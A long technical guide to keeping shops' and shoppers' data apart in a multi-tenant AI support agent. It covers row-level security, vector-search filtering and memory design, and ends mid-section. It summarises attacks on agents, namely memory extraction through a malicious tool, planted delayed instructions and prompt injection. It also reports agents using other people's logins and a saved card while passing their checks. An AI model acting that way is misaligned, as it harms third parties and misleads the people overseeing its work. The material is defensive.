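Even when the model can't choose the shop, it still supplies the order number, and a shopper can type any number. Permission to use the lookup tool doesn't determine which orders she may see. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness in MCP, where users authorize a tool rather than each particular call.

Order numbers are often easy to guess. If a shop takes 20 orders a day and numbers them in sequence, a week's orders use only 140 numbers. A shopper can try numbers close to the one on her own recent order. Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, and it existed long before agents did.

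Opper, which sells software for building AI applications, publishes a sample support agent whose order tool takes an email address and an order number. The model fills in both from the conversation. A customer's former partner would probably know the email address and would only have to guess the order number.

The tool's own code should check who owns the order. `lookup_order(order_id)` should return an order only if it belongs to both the shop and the shopper in the verified token. The *LangChain security guide* from Arcjet, a security vendor, also recommends taking identity from server-controlled data and authorizing access in each tool's code. An internal support agent may not need to check each order, because its users are employees whose job is to open any customer's order.

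The tool should give the same reply for another customer's order number as for one that doesn't exist. Otherwise, a competitor posing as a shopper could find out which numbers are in use and estimate the shop's sales. Long random order numbers would make guessing impractical, but they can't replace the ownership check, because an attacker could also get order numbers from forwarded emails and parcel labels.

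The provider can also hide real order numbers from the model. A tool called `list_my_orders()` could return the shopper's recent orders labelled 1, 2 and 3, while the server stores which order each label refers to. When the model calls a tool to get the status of order 2, the server looks up the label in that session's list. Other shoppers' orders aren't in the list, so the model can't request them. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, because the shopper can only refer to orders she has permission to see. If she types a full order number, code can match it against her list.

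The gateway can add a further check on sensitive actions. An example policy from AWS permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned in the same session within the past hour. The shop provider could similarly allow a refund only for an order that the lookup tool returned earlier in the conversation. However, if the lookup returns other people's orders, the rule will allow refunds for those too.

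Systems built for staff often lack checks on individual records. In AWS's clinic sample, the patient tool takes a patient's identifier, and the credentials limit the tool to one clinic. The login token includes the user's role, but AWS marks that field as reserved for future use, and its post describes no rule about which patients' records a user may open. A clinic might accept this for its doctors, but it couldn't safely open the same assistant to patients. The hotel system has a similar gap, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge. Its role checks determine which tools an employee may use but don't distinguish between rows or columns of data.

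A shopper's own order may also contain fields that she shouldn't see, such as a fraud score or an employee's comments. In the hotel system, every tool result passes through one function that masks contact details and shortens dates of birth to the year, so the masking applies even if the programmer of a new tool forgets about it. In a test on 500 records, no unmasked fragment of six or more characters from a phone number or email address got through. The function recognises personal data by column name, so it can miss a phone number in a column with an uninformative name. For the shop agent, a list of permitted fields is safer than a list of fields to hide. The order lookup might return only the items, the delivery status and the expected date. If a programmer later added a field to the order table, it would stay out of the model's context until somebody allowed it.

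## Enforcing tenant scope in databases and search indexes

The order lookup now takes the shop and the shopper from a verified token, but this protects nobody until code filters the database query by both. An internal agent often needs no tenant filter because all the rows belong to one organisation. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026), a database vendor's guide, says that database-level isolation mostly adds maintenance for a tool with only one customer.

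### Three places for the filter

The simplest approach is for programmers to write the tenant filter into each tool's query. With 30 tools and 20 tables, there could be up to 600 places to forget it. A query without the filter returns the right rows in a test with one shop, but in production it also returns other shops' rows, without an error. This mistake appears even in Cockroach Labs' sample code, where a comment describes a tenant filter added as an extra precaution, but the query below it has none. The sample is still safe because the database applies its own filter.

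A second approach is a query builder, code that creates every query and always adds the tenant filter. In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues studied, the builder can't start without the user's entitlement, and the guarded database connection crashes if a programmer gives it plain SQL. The builder puts the tenant filter first and wraps the programmer's own conditions in parentheses, so that an "or" among them can't let in other tenants' rows. For a user with no tenants, it adds a condition that is always false, because omitting the filter would expose every tenant's rows. But the database account can still read every row, so code that opens its own connection bypasses the filter.

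The third approach puts the filter in the database. Row-level security limits every query to the rows the current session may see. Databases that lack this feature, such as MySQL, can use restricted views, which are stored queries that programs can read like tables. Each view includes the tenant filter, and the agent's account can read the views but not the underlying tables. When Baig and colleagues tried this on a local copy of their system, the database refused a query that named an underlying table. Their production system still uses the builder because changing the main database requires approval.

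| Where the filter is | A programmer forgets the filter | Code bypasses the usual path |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool's query | Other shops' rows come back, with no error | Other shops' rows come back |
| One query builder | The builder adds it, and hand-written SQL crashes | Every shop's rows are readable |
| Row-level security | The database adds it | The filter still applies, unless the account is exempt |
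| Restricted views | The view already contains it | The database refuses the query |

The shop provider should put the tenant filter in the database if it can. A query builder is still useful in addition, for example to record which tables each query touched.

### A policy for the 200 shops

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the provider could protect the orders table like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
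ALTER TABLE orders FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_shop ON orders
  USING      (shop_id = current_setting('app.shop_id', true))
  WITH CHECK (shop_id = current_setting('app.shop_id', true));
```

Before each query, the tool's code reads the shop from the verified token and passes it to the database:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.shop_id', 'shop-017', true);
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = 1042;
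COMMIT;
```

The order query doesn't mention a shop, but it can return only shop 17's order 1042. The `USING` line controls which existing rows a query can see or change. The `WITH CHECK` line controls which rows the query can write, so the agent can't add an order to another shop or move one there. If the code doesn't set a shop, no row matches, so the query returns nothing.

The `FORCE` line extends the row-level security policy to the account that owns the table, but Cockroach Labs warns that administrator accounts still bypass it. The agent therefore needs an account without administrator rights.

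This policy only separates one shop's data from another's. For shoppers, the provider can create a separate database account with a policy that also requires the order's customer number to match the shopper's. Both conditions have to be in the same policy, because PostgreSQL normally shows a row if any one policy allows it. Putting the customer number check in a separate policy would therefore widen access.

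### Joined tables

Queries often combine tables. To show the manager who placed an order, a tool might join the orders to a table of customers:

```sql
SELECT o.order_id, c.name, c.phone
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.shop_id = 'shop-017';
```

The filter covers the orders but not the customers. This is harmless if each order points to a customer record from the same shop. But the hotel system had a shared guest registry, so a booking at one hotel often pointed to a record that another hotel had created.

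Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the relationships between tables in their database crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst relationship, 15.72% of rows crossed, and every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a provider can't estimate its own exposure from these figures. The researchers counted the crossings without running the unsafe join on guests' data.

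The guests in these records had booked at both hotels, so the leak is less serious than showing a stranger's details. But a guest may have given a private number to the first hotel and not the second.

Adding `AND c.shop_id = o.shop_id` to the join fixes the query. In the hotel system, programmers must declare each join, and the builder adds this condition itself. It also records the joined table in the log, which previously listed only the main table. With row-level security, the provider needs a policy on every table that contains tenant data, because a policy on the orders table does not protect the customers table. The corrected query will show no name when the customer record belongs to another shop, so each shop should have its own record of the customer.

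### Reused connections

Opening a database connection takes time, so most software keeps a pool of open connections and reuses them across requests. A sample on the blog tianpan.co (2026) sets the tenant for the whole connection, and the post warns that if nothing resets the value, the next request can run with the previous tenant's scope. A shopper at shop 18 can then get data from shop 17, even though the SQL is correct and the policy works.

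Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a new connection for every request. They had called the delay negligible, then measured it at 638 ms, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They connected through a virtual private network to a copy of the database, so a provider whose agent and database are in the same data centre should expect a much smaller delay. They now think a pool of connections, each reset at handover, would be the better design, but they haven't built it.

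The shop policy above avoids most of the problem because the final `true` in `set_config` sets the shop for a single transaction. When the transaction ends, PostgreSQL discards the value, so a later request that fails to set its own shop gets no rows. Cockroach Labs recommends the same method for pooled connections.

### Missing tenant keys

A tenant filter on the shop field excludes rows where that field is empty. In one busy table of the hotel system, more than three quarters of the rows had no shop, and the builder and the views hid them from everyone. No data leaks this way, but the answers can be badly wrong. If a manager asked for last month's sales, the agent could confidently report a total based on a quarter of them.

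The more serious danger is that a programmer who gets complaints about missing orders may try the obvious fix of changing the filter to include rows with no shop, which shows those rows to all 200 shops. The provider should instead find which shop owns each row, fill in the field, and make the database reject new rows that don't name a shop.

A query builder also depends on an accurate description of the tables. Baig and colleagues found three errors in theirs, one of which had caused the system to return deleted records. They now compare the description with the live database every time they run their tests.

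### The cost of filtering by several shops

Filtering by one shop is usually fast because the database can use an index, a sorted list that leads to that shop's rows. Filtering by several shops, for a user who has more than one, can be much slower if a programmer writes the query badly.

Baig and colleagues compared several ways of filtering a large table by three tenants. The slowest used a function to check each row's tenant against the user's list, so the database had to scan the entire index, which took a median of 5,781 ms. A version suitable for a view turned the list into a small temporary table and looked up each tenant in the index, which took 101 ms. Both returned the same rows, so the 57-fold difference comes from how the filter was written and isn't the overhead of tenant isolation itself.

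With their production builder, a query took about 1.1 seconds for 10 tenants. For 15, the database switched to another index and the query took 10 seconds. The view-style filter took only 1.5 seconds for 20 tenants. They attribute the slowdown to the lack of an index combining the tenant with the field that marks deleted rows, but they couldn't add one to test this.

All these timings come from one hotel company's MySQL database under live traffic. Other databases will have the same problems, but possibly not the same ratios or the same jump after 10 tenants. About a fifth of the tables had no index on the tenant, and the better filter did not change how the database searched them.

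Most sessions in the shop example cover a single shop, so the set problem arises only in tools such as the manager's three-shop comparison. But even a one-tenant filter needs testing. The hotel builder's query took 1,378 ms with one tenant and 339 ms with two, because the database chose a poor plan for the one-tenant query.

### An agent that writes its own SQL

Fixed tools can't answer every question a manager might ask about her sales, so some providers let the model write the query. Mondal's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security*, a post on AWS's blog, describes how PAR Technology did this for over 300 restaurant businesses. A franchise owner who asks for last week's sales should get the total for her two restaurants, while a brand manager asking the same question should get the total for all 200 in the chain.

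In PAR Technology's first version, the model wrote the whole query, including the filter. The company abandoned this design before launch because it couldn't rely on the model to apply the filter every time.

Ordinary code now writes the filter before the model gets involved. It uses the user's verified identity to create several named subqueries. One lists the restaurants the user may see, and the others select only those restaurants' rows from the sales and store tables. The model receives the names and columns of these subqueries and writes a query over them. Software then combines the subqueries and the model's query into one statement and runs it. According to *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026), Tursio, a database search product, also inserts filters as subqueries, but an administrator supplies the filters.

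This is a large improvement, because even if the model omits every filter, its query returns only the user's own rows, provided it reads from the subqueries. But the combined statement reads the underlying tables, so the account that runs it must have access to them. If the model's part of the query named one of those tables directly, nothing described in the post would stop it from reading every restaurant's sales.

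PAR hides table names from the model, arguing that it can't refer to tables it hasn't seen. This is weak protection because an attacker can guess a table called `orders` or learn its name from an error message. Despite the post's title, PAR's design is closer to a query builder than to row-level security, and like a query builder, it can't restrict queries that bypass it.

PAR reports over 50,000 queries in production and no incidents of cross-tenant exposure. The company is describing its own system, and the figure doesn't show how many of those queries were attacks or whether PAR would have detected a leak.

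A provider can close the gap by giving the account access only to restricted views, or by putting row-level security on the underlying tables. If the row-level policy relies on a setting such as `app.shop_id`, a PostgreSQL query can change that setting, so a hostile user could get a model that writes SQL to switch shops first. One remedy is to give each shop its own database account and have the policy check the account's name instead of the setting. According to Baig and colleagues, some databases can also lock the session's scope until the connection closes.

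The provider can also check the SQL before running it. A talk proposal on the conference site Hasgeek describes combining table permissions and forced row-level security with a parser that breaks each query into its parts and rejects queries that use a forbidden table or operation. For PAR, such a parser could allow only the prepared subqueries.

### Tenant filters in vector search

The agent finds help articles through vector search, which matches text by meaning rather than exact words. Software turns each article and the shopper's question into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The search index then returns the articles whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This ranking doesn't take permission into account, so another shop's refund policy can come first.

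The provider can keep shops apart in three ways:

- With separate indexes, each shop's articles are in their own index, and a search opens only that one. The provider has more indexes to maintain and has to copy any articles that all shops share.
- With filtering before the search, one index holds everything, but each article carries a shop label and the search considers only those with the right label.
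- With filtering after the search, the index finds the best matches among all the articles, and code then discards those from other shops.

Filtering afterwards is the easiest to build, but it often leaves the agent with nothing to read. If all 200 shops have the same number of articles, each owns 0.5% of the index. Suppose relevance is unrelated to ownership, which is roughly true of refund policies because they all look alike. The top ten results then contain 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 of the shop's articles on average, and the chance that they include even one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. Fetching more results helps only slowly:

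| Results fetched before filtering | The shop's own articles, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 10 | Over 99% |

In most searches, the shopper would hear that the shop has no refund policy, or the model might invent one. A question about a product that only one shop sells would work better because that shop's articles would rank near the top.

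*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) measured how many relevant results are lost when software filters by tenant after the search. No other tenant's text got through, but the search missed more of the user's own results as the index grew. With 100 pieces of text in the index, it found all the relevant results that the user was allowed to see. With 1,000 it found 10% of them, and with 50,000 only 0.2%. The paper recommends databases that can filter during the search.

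A provider should test whether tenants' searches miss relevant records, even if it has row-level security. Some databases speed up vector search by finding a limited number of close matches first and then applying the policy to those. If most of the matches belong to other tenants, the search can leave out relevant records that the tenant is allowed to see.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says filtering after the search is not enough on its own, because a single failure gives the model another tenant's text. Its example system filters before the search, checks the results afterwards, and keeps the most sensitive documents in a separate index. The shop provider could do the same, with separate indexes for the five pharmacies. It could also run 200 small indexes if its software creates them automatically.

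OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* similarly calls for vector stores that check permissions and strict partitioning between groups of users. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list keeps the category and ranks it ninth of ten, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

### Measured leak rates

Published leak rates for shared indexes range from 0.2% to 100%, mainly because researchers tested very different things. Arceo and Narsing built a test with three invented tenants and 300 documents, then had users of one tenant ask for another's documents. Without a filter, 98% to 100% of these requests returned forbidden text. With the filter, none did, including 90 attempts that used prompt injection. The high rate is expected when users ask an unfiltered shared index for other tenants' documents, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary questions cause leaks.

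*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), a draft paper, compared filtering in application code with filtering in PostgreSQL. Across 1,000 simulated queries, the application leaked data in 0.2% and the database in none. The 0.2% rate depends on which bugs the simulation included in the application's filter. The paper reports the speed of the filtered search but not whether it still found the best documents.

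All filters depend on correct labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, reports that filters inside the database eliminated leaks between tenants, but that some other defences remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels. In the same survey, an AI system that judged which documents a user's role allowed scored worse than a simple fixed filter. The provider's software should set each article's label from the verified identity of whoever uploads it, because a hostile shop that could write its own labels could put an article full of planted instructions into a competitor's search results.

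The filter also has to cover every way of reaching a document. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a store in which groups of agents within one tenant were not supposed to read each other's records. About 44% of searches from the wrong group returned the record. When an agent from the wrong group requested a record by its number, the store returned it in all 164 attempts, because the code for that path checked only the tenant. A shop index could fail the same way if its search had a filter but the tool that opens a full article didn't.

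### What a correct filter can still reveal

Users can sometimes learn about rows that are hidden from them. PostgreSQL may apply a user's search condition before the security policy so that it can use an index. It then discards any matching rows the user may not see, which takes slightly longer than finding no match. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) combined many timing measurements to reconstruct whole hidden rows. They also recovered words and approximate text from hidden documents in two popular search engines, where those documents still affected the relevance scores of visible ones.

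One of the researchers works for MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the paper passed peer review at USENIX Security, a leading conference. The attacks need a user who can run many detailed queries, such as searches for values within a range. An order lookup that accepts only an exact order number is of little use to an attacker. An agent that writes SQL on request could give him almost everything he needs, though the provider can limit the kinds of query it may run. For the pharmacies, separate tables and indexes remove the problem, because other shops' queries no longer search the structures that hold the pharmacies' rows.

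## Separating memory between users and tenants

Filters in databases and search indexes protect records that the shops already had. An agent with memory also creates records from conversations, such as a note that a shopper wants parcels left with a neighbour, and adds them to the context of later conversations. An internal agent can often keep all these notes together because its users all work for the same organisation. If the shop provider did this, one shopper's note could appear in a stranger's chat at another shop.

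### Four kinds of memory

Session history is the current conversation, including tool results. Long-term user memory holds facts and preferences for use in one person's later sessions. Tenant-wide knowledge applies to everyone at one shop, for example that the shop doesn't ship glass on Fridays. Shared lessons apply at every shop, for example that the agent should look up an order before it searches the refund policy.

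The shop provider could set these rules:

| Memory | Who may write | Who may read | How long it lasts | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session history | The software, as the conversation goes on | That session only | A day, so that the shopper can resume | It expires automatically |
| User memory | The user, or the agent within a fixed list of fields | The same user at the same shop | A year after the last use | The user removes entries or closes the account |
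| Tenant-wide knowledge | Employees the shop has authorised | Every session at that shop, except for entries marked staff-only | Until an employee replaces it | An employee removes it, or the provider erases it when the shop leaves |
| Shared lessons | The provider's own staff | Every session | Until the next review | Staff withdraw it from all shops at once |

The agent shouldn't automatically add information from conversations to tenant-wide knowledge, because a hostile shopper could then write to that knowledge. An anonymous visitor gets only a session history, because there is no verified identity to attach longer-term memory to.

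The manager needs a separate user memory for each of her three shops. Otherwise, a supplier's price that she mentions while working in shop A could appear in her session at shop B. A shopper with accounts at two shops also needs two memories, even if she uses the same email address at both.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) sorts memories by whether they are specific to a user, to an agent, to both or to neither. The distinction between agents matters if the provider runs several, because a lesson about the refund tool is useless to an agent without that tool. The scheme has no level for tenants, so the shop provider would have to add one.

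### Building a memory key

A memory key is the label under which software stores a memory and finds it again. AWS's clinic sample builds the key from the service tier, the clinic and the user:

`actor_id = f"{tier}-{clinic_id}-{user_id}"`

For a Dr Smith at clinic A, this gives `basic-clinic-a-dr.smith@clinic-a.com`. The sample then uses the key in two namespaces, which work like folders:

```
clinic/{actor_id}/facts/{session_id}
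clinic/{actor_id}/preferences
```

The first holds clinical facts from one session. The second holds preferences that carry over to all of the doctor's sessions.

A provider that copies this design should change some details. Hyphens separate the parts of the key but can also appear inside them, so a user called `east-lee` at a clinic called `north` gets the same key as a user called `lee` at a clinic called `north-east`. The sample's clinic names don't collide, but those of 200 shops that choose their own might. The key uses the doctor's login name, although the token contains a permanent user number. If a clinic reuses a former employee's login name, the new employee may inherit the old memories. Because the key includes the tier, a clinic that upgrades gets new keys. Unless the provider moves the old memories, the agent will no longer find them, and a deletion request that uses the new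 key won't delete them.

For a shopper, a safer namespace would be `shop-017/user-58213/preferences`, with both numbers taken from the verified token.

Even a well-built key only specifies where a memory is and doesn't stop anyone from reading it. Software with access to the whole store can look up any key, and a key made from an email address is easy to guess. AWS therefore pairs the key with temporary credentials that work only for one clinic and one user.

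*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, puts the check in the storage layer, where every read is filtered by the agent's identifier. Anyone who supplies the right identifier can still read everything stored under it, up to 1,000 entries per call. If the shop provider gave its pooled agent a single identifier, all 200 shops' memories would be stored under it, so the provider would also need to filter by shop and user.

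*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures stopped one user's memories from reaching another: splitting the memory store by user, filtering searches by owner, or checking each entry's owner before adding it to the context. A provider that combines two of them is still protected if one has a bug.

### Checking the user as well as the tenant

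A memory service also has to enforce limits within each tenant. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found leaks between groups of agents in a service that some of the researchers had built. In the test, one agent in each of four groups wrote two secrets, one for its group and one for itself, and all 24 agents then searched for every secret.

The service leaked secrets in 72 of 164 searches by agents that had no right to them, or about 44% (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 51.6%). A search counted as a leak if the service returned the forbidden record, whether or not a model then read or repeated it. Each search used the secret's own wording as the query, so ordinary questions would probably have retrieved fewer forbidden records. In a second test, agents from the wrong group found none of the facts they searched for in 80 attempts, so the leak rate depends on the test.

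The agents had fetched secrets by number using a tenant-wide key, which was supposed to give access to everything. When the researchers switched to a credential for a single agent, they found the real fault: the service identified the agent correctly but ignored that identity when it looked up the record. The company fixed this the next day, and a repeat test returned none of 36 forbidden records.

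None of these tests tried to cross from one tenant to another, so they don't show whether the service keeps tenants apart. For the shop provider, a similar failure would let a shopper see another shopper's notes at the same shop. The software should therefore check both the shop and the user each time it searches for a memory or opens one by number.

### A harmless preference that changes someone else's answer

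An employee at one shop might tell the agent that a parcel is "late" only after ten days. If the agent saves this as a lesson shared across shops, it may wrongly tell a shopper at another shop that she can't have a refund for a parcel that is a week overdue. This can happen without an attack or a leak of personal data.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this happens in two agents with different kinds of shared memory. One answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, and reuses earlier questions and their solutions as examples. The other manages a simulated Slack workspace and sees everyone's conversation history. Both ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

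The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who introduced them, such as using "last year" to mean the past 12 months. They paired each one with up to three later tasks it might disturb, choosing only tasks the agent completed correctly without the convention. They ran each pair three times and counted how often the convention changed the result. They then repeated the test with a model that rewrote each conversation to remove personal preferences and local definitions before the agent stored it.

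| Data | Results changed, original memory | Results changed, cleaned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates show that an agent often applies one user's convention to another user when their tasks are similar. They don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose related tasks.

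Cleaning worked well on Slack, where the memory contained only conversation. The hospital memories also contained database code. When the cleaning model removed the sentence asking for rounded figures, for example, the rounding stayed in the code and the agent copied it. In the eICU test with the original memory, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

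The shop provider can avoid the refund error by storing each shop's definition of "late" as a setting that code reads, so the agent doesn't need to learn it from conversations. If the agent also writes sales queries, the provider should keep each shop's saved queries separate.

### Another person's password in memory

An agent whose memory contains passwords can also act in the wrong person's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this with 99 simulated users of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, putting all 763 of their past logins into one shared memory. In the main setup, the memory search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. This figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes in memory. Only splitting the store by user removed the problem completely.

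However, the agents rarely used the wrong logins. DeepSeek's model did so in at most 3 of 60 runs when the retrieved notes kept their original wording, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

To find out when agents would use another person's login, the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with someone else's, worded as if it belonged to the user. Each of seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. The benchmark's checks sometimes missed this. In one run, the agent used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and passed all nine tests.

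Naming the owner in each note, with nothing else changed, reduced the misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins helped much less, reducing misuse by Sonnet from 31 to 25 of 35 runs. Naming the owner also slightly reduced task completion when the memory contained only the user's own logins, by three to five tasks for each model.

But the agents treated whoever the note named as the owner. When it wrongly named the requester, the two models tested used the other person's login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from a verified session, and treat it as an addition to access control.

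The shop agent doesn't need to remember passwords, because the server holds the users' tokens. Naming the owner of other stored facts, such as delivery addresses, might also help, though the study tested only logins.

### Users and tools that extract memories

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) examined agents that save private conversations and reuse them as examples. An attacker who could only send messages, with no view of the system's internals, extracted stored records. The amount leaked depended on how the developers had configured the memory.

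Giving each user a separate memory stops this attack between users, because an attacker's messages can then retrieve only his own records. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory company Mem0 all tie each user's memories to an identifier for this reason, but it also shows that a malicious tool can still extract the memories.

The attacker in this case runs an outside service that the agent uses, such as parcel tracking. When a shopper asks about a delivery, the service's reply can influence which of her memories the agent retrieves and get the agent to include them in its next call to the service. This doesn't breach the separation between users, because the agent reads only the memories of the user it is serving.

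Gao and colleagues tested this on agents they had built, with 200 records from medical conversations in memory. After 200 user requests that called the malicious tool, the attacker had extracted 80.0% of the records from an agent running on GPT-5 mini, 75.5% from one on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% from one on a DeepSeek model. Earlier extraction methods, adapted to the same setting, obtained at most 32.5% from these three agents.

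In a more realistic test, users called the tool only 20 times, and the attacker still obtained 47.0%. The attack could restart itself during later requests by leaving instructions in the agent's memory. A memory system with stricter retrieval controls reduced the leak from 80.0% to 55.0%, which is still serious.

The agents were simulated and ran on models from 2025, and the attacker must already control a tool the agent uses. But one tracking service may serve all 200 shops, so a dishonest supplier could collect memories from shoppers at all of them.

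The shop provider can block most of this route with the same argument limits that protect its other tools. If the tracking tool accepts only a tracking number, and code takes that number from the order record, the agent can't send a shopper's memories through the tool. The software should also search memory using only the user's own messages, so that a tool's reply can't affect which entries are retrieved. Each search should return few entries. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the attacker obtained about 60% of the records when each search returned two, and 90.5% when it returned six.

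### Planted memories

A user can also plant records in memory to affect another user. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 attack called MINJA, in which a user sends only ordinary queries to an agent with shared memory. The agent saves the resulting records, then retrieves and acts on them while serving another user. Like extraction by messages, this attack depends on users sharing a memory.

Separating memories doesn't stop an outsider from getting text into a user's memory. If a manager asks the agent to summarize the day's orders, a delivery note planted by the outsider could lead the agent to save a false preference, such as that she wants sales reports sent to a new address. The agent might act on it weeks later, when she asks for a report.

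*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies attacks with this kind of delay. Agents that resisted most attacks within a single request were still vulnerable when hostile text took effect in a later, unrelated request. The later request adds no hostile text, so a filter that inspects only new messages and tool results has nothing to detect. The study compared text stored in the session's context, in memory and in reusable skills, which are procedures that the agent saves for later tasks. Skills were the most vulnerable overall.

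The shop provider can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent may remember. A preferred language or a choice between home delivery and pickup can be stored in a field that accepts only a few values, so the field can't hold instructions. The software can show the user any free-text memory and save it only if she clicks to confirm. It should also record where each entry came from, so that staff who find one planted note can search for others from the same source.

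A memory entry should never grant permission. Even if an entry reads "the manager has approved refunds above $50", the refund tool should apply its usual limit.

### What shared learning gains

If users' memories are entirely separate, the agent may have to work out the same task again for every user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sharing helps. Their system, ShareMem, shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences private. For example, a shared coding procedure might include a step for looking up the user's naming rules, without containing any user's rules.

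They compared ShareMem with separate memories on three benchmarks, using four models:

| Benchmark | Measure | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | Correct steps | 2.35 to 4.10 |
| Delivery, travel and other services | Tasks completed | 1.25 to 2.46 |
| Coding over several sessions | Score out of 100 | 0.16 to 2.91 |

Sharing memory between users helps mostly by filling gaps in a user's own history. In web navigation, sharing added 4.10 points when users had no earlier experience of the website, 1.30 points when their histories covered about half of the tasks' websites, and nothing when their histories covered almost all of them. Most shoppers contact a shop only occasionally, so the agent would learn very little from each shopper's own history, and sharing could be useful.

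Sharing memories also spreads mistakes. Building the memories from agents' own attempts instead of human demonstrations lowered performance by 5.90 points with sharing and 1.53 points without it. The shared memories were usually about the same website as the task, which probably made their quality matter more.

Another version of the system also shared preferences, each labeled with its owner. Agents sometimes applied other people's preferences despite the labels and an instruction not to, and this version completed fewer tasks on average than ShareMem with each of the four models. The main experiments include no hostile contributor, so the gains don't show that sharing is safe between competing shops.

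### Conditions for sharing a lesson

*Who Remembers What?* contrasts three ways to decide what users may share. SkillClaw gives everyone skills that have passed a validation step, FederatedSkill exchanges condensed improvements to skills, and Collaborative Memory uses access rules to separate private memories from shared ones. The shop provider could similarly require that a memory be reviewed, generalised or permitted by access rules before it is shared.

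| Condition | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A person can notice business secrets and strange instructions | Subtle errors, especially if there are many lessons to read |
| Generalisation | Removes names, addresses and local rules | Rules hidden in code, and facts that identify a shop without naming it |
| Access control | Keeps a lesson away from people who shouldn't read it | Whether the lesson is correct or suits those who may read it |

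Access control is most useful within a shop, where some knowledge is for employees only. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that without enforced limits on shared memory, one user's private facts can reach people who shouldn't have them. But access control can't make a lesson safe to share with all 200 shops, because everyone is meant to use it.

Generalisation is therefore the first step for a lesson that crosses between shops, but the hospital results showed that it isn't enough by itself. A lesson can also reveal something about a shop after the names are removed. "Customers often return the blue glass vase because it arrives cracked" contains no personal data, but if only one shop sells that vase, its competitors learn about its problem.

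A person should review the lessons that remain. Automated validation can confirm that a procedure works, but a working procedure can still leak a secret or send data to the wrong place. Reviewing 20 proposed lessons a month at 15 minutes each takes five hours of staff time. The provider can't safely replace this review with a rule that accepts any lesson arising independently at several shops, because a hostile tenant can open several shops.

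The provider could then publish each approved lesson in the agent's general instructions and store nothing else across tenants. An internal agent can share more freely, because its users work for the same employer and can correct one another. It still needs to keep one team's conventions from changing another team's answers, since both agents Yang and colleagues tested represent a single organisation.

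### Deleting a memory

Suppose a shopper once mentioned an allergy and now asks the shop to forget it. The agent may have copied the allergy from the session history into her user memory, and from there into a summary, so deleting one entry leaves the others.

*GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose users share a memory, includes tests of deletion. In some cases, the agent reconstructed deleted information from history the system had kept, or confirmed it when asked. It should have responded as if it had no such memory. A provider should therefore check deletion with direct questions, such as "Am I allergic to nuts?", as well as open ones.

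Some systems hide deleted entries instead of erasing them. In memorywire, reads skip any row with a deletion date, but the row stays in the database. This lets users undo a mistaken deletion, but the provider needs a second process to permanently erase hidden rows after a set time. Backups and traces also contain copies, which need their own time limits.

To find every copy, the software has to record which memories came from which. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested a service that does this, using 50 chains of four entries, each entry derived from the one before. The service could trace every chain from the last entry back to the first. Deletion requires tracing in the opposite direction, from the original to everything derived from it, so the provider should store links both ways. If a lesson shared by all the shops contains a detail from the deleted conversation,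 staff should withdraw the lesson and rewrite it without that detail.

Corrections can fail too. In another test, the same service received pairs of contradictory facts. In all 90 cases where it accepted both, it marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of 400 writes, mostly because they looked like duplicates. Some of these were exact copies that the test had produced by accident. Others were real corrections, which can look like duplicates because "deliver to the office" and "deliver to the house" are nearly the same text. A shopper could change her delivery preference and find that the agent still uses the old one. Storing the preference in a single field that each new value overwrites avoids the problem and leaves only one entry to delete.

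## Limiting the actions and spending a user may request

A shopper can abuse her own permissions even when databases and memories are separate. She can make a false refund claim, get the agent to send unwanted email under the shop's name, or run up the provider's bill with costly requests. An internal agent needs fewer limits on actions and spending because an employer can check an employee's claims afterward and take the money out of her pay, while the shop provider may not know who the shopper was.

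### How well models resist dishonest customers

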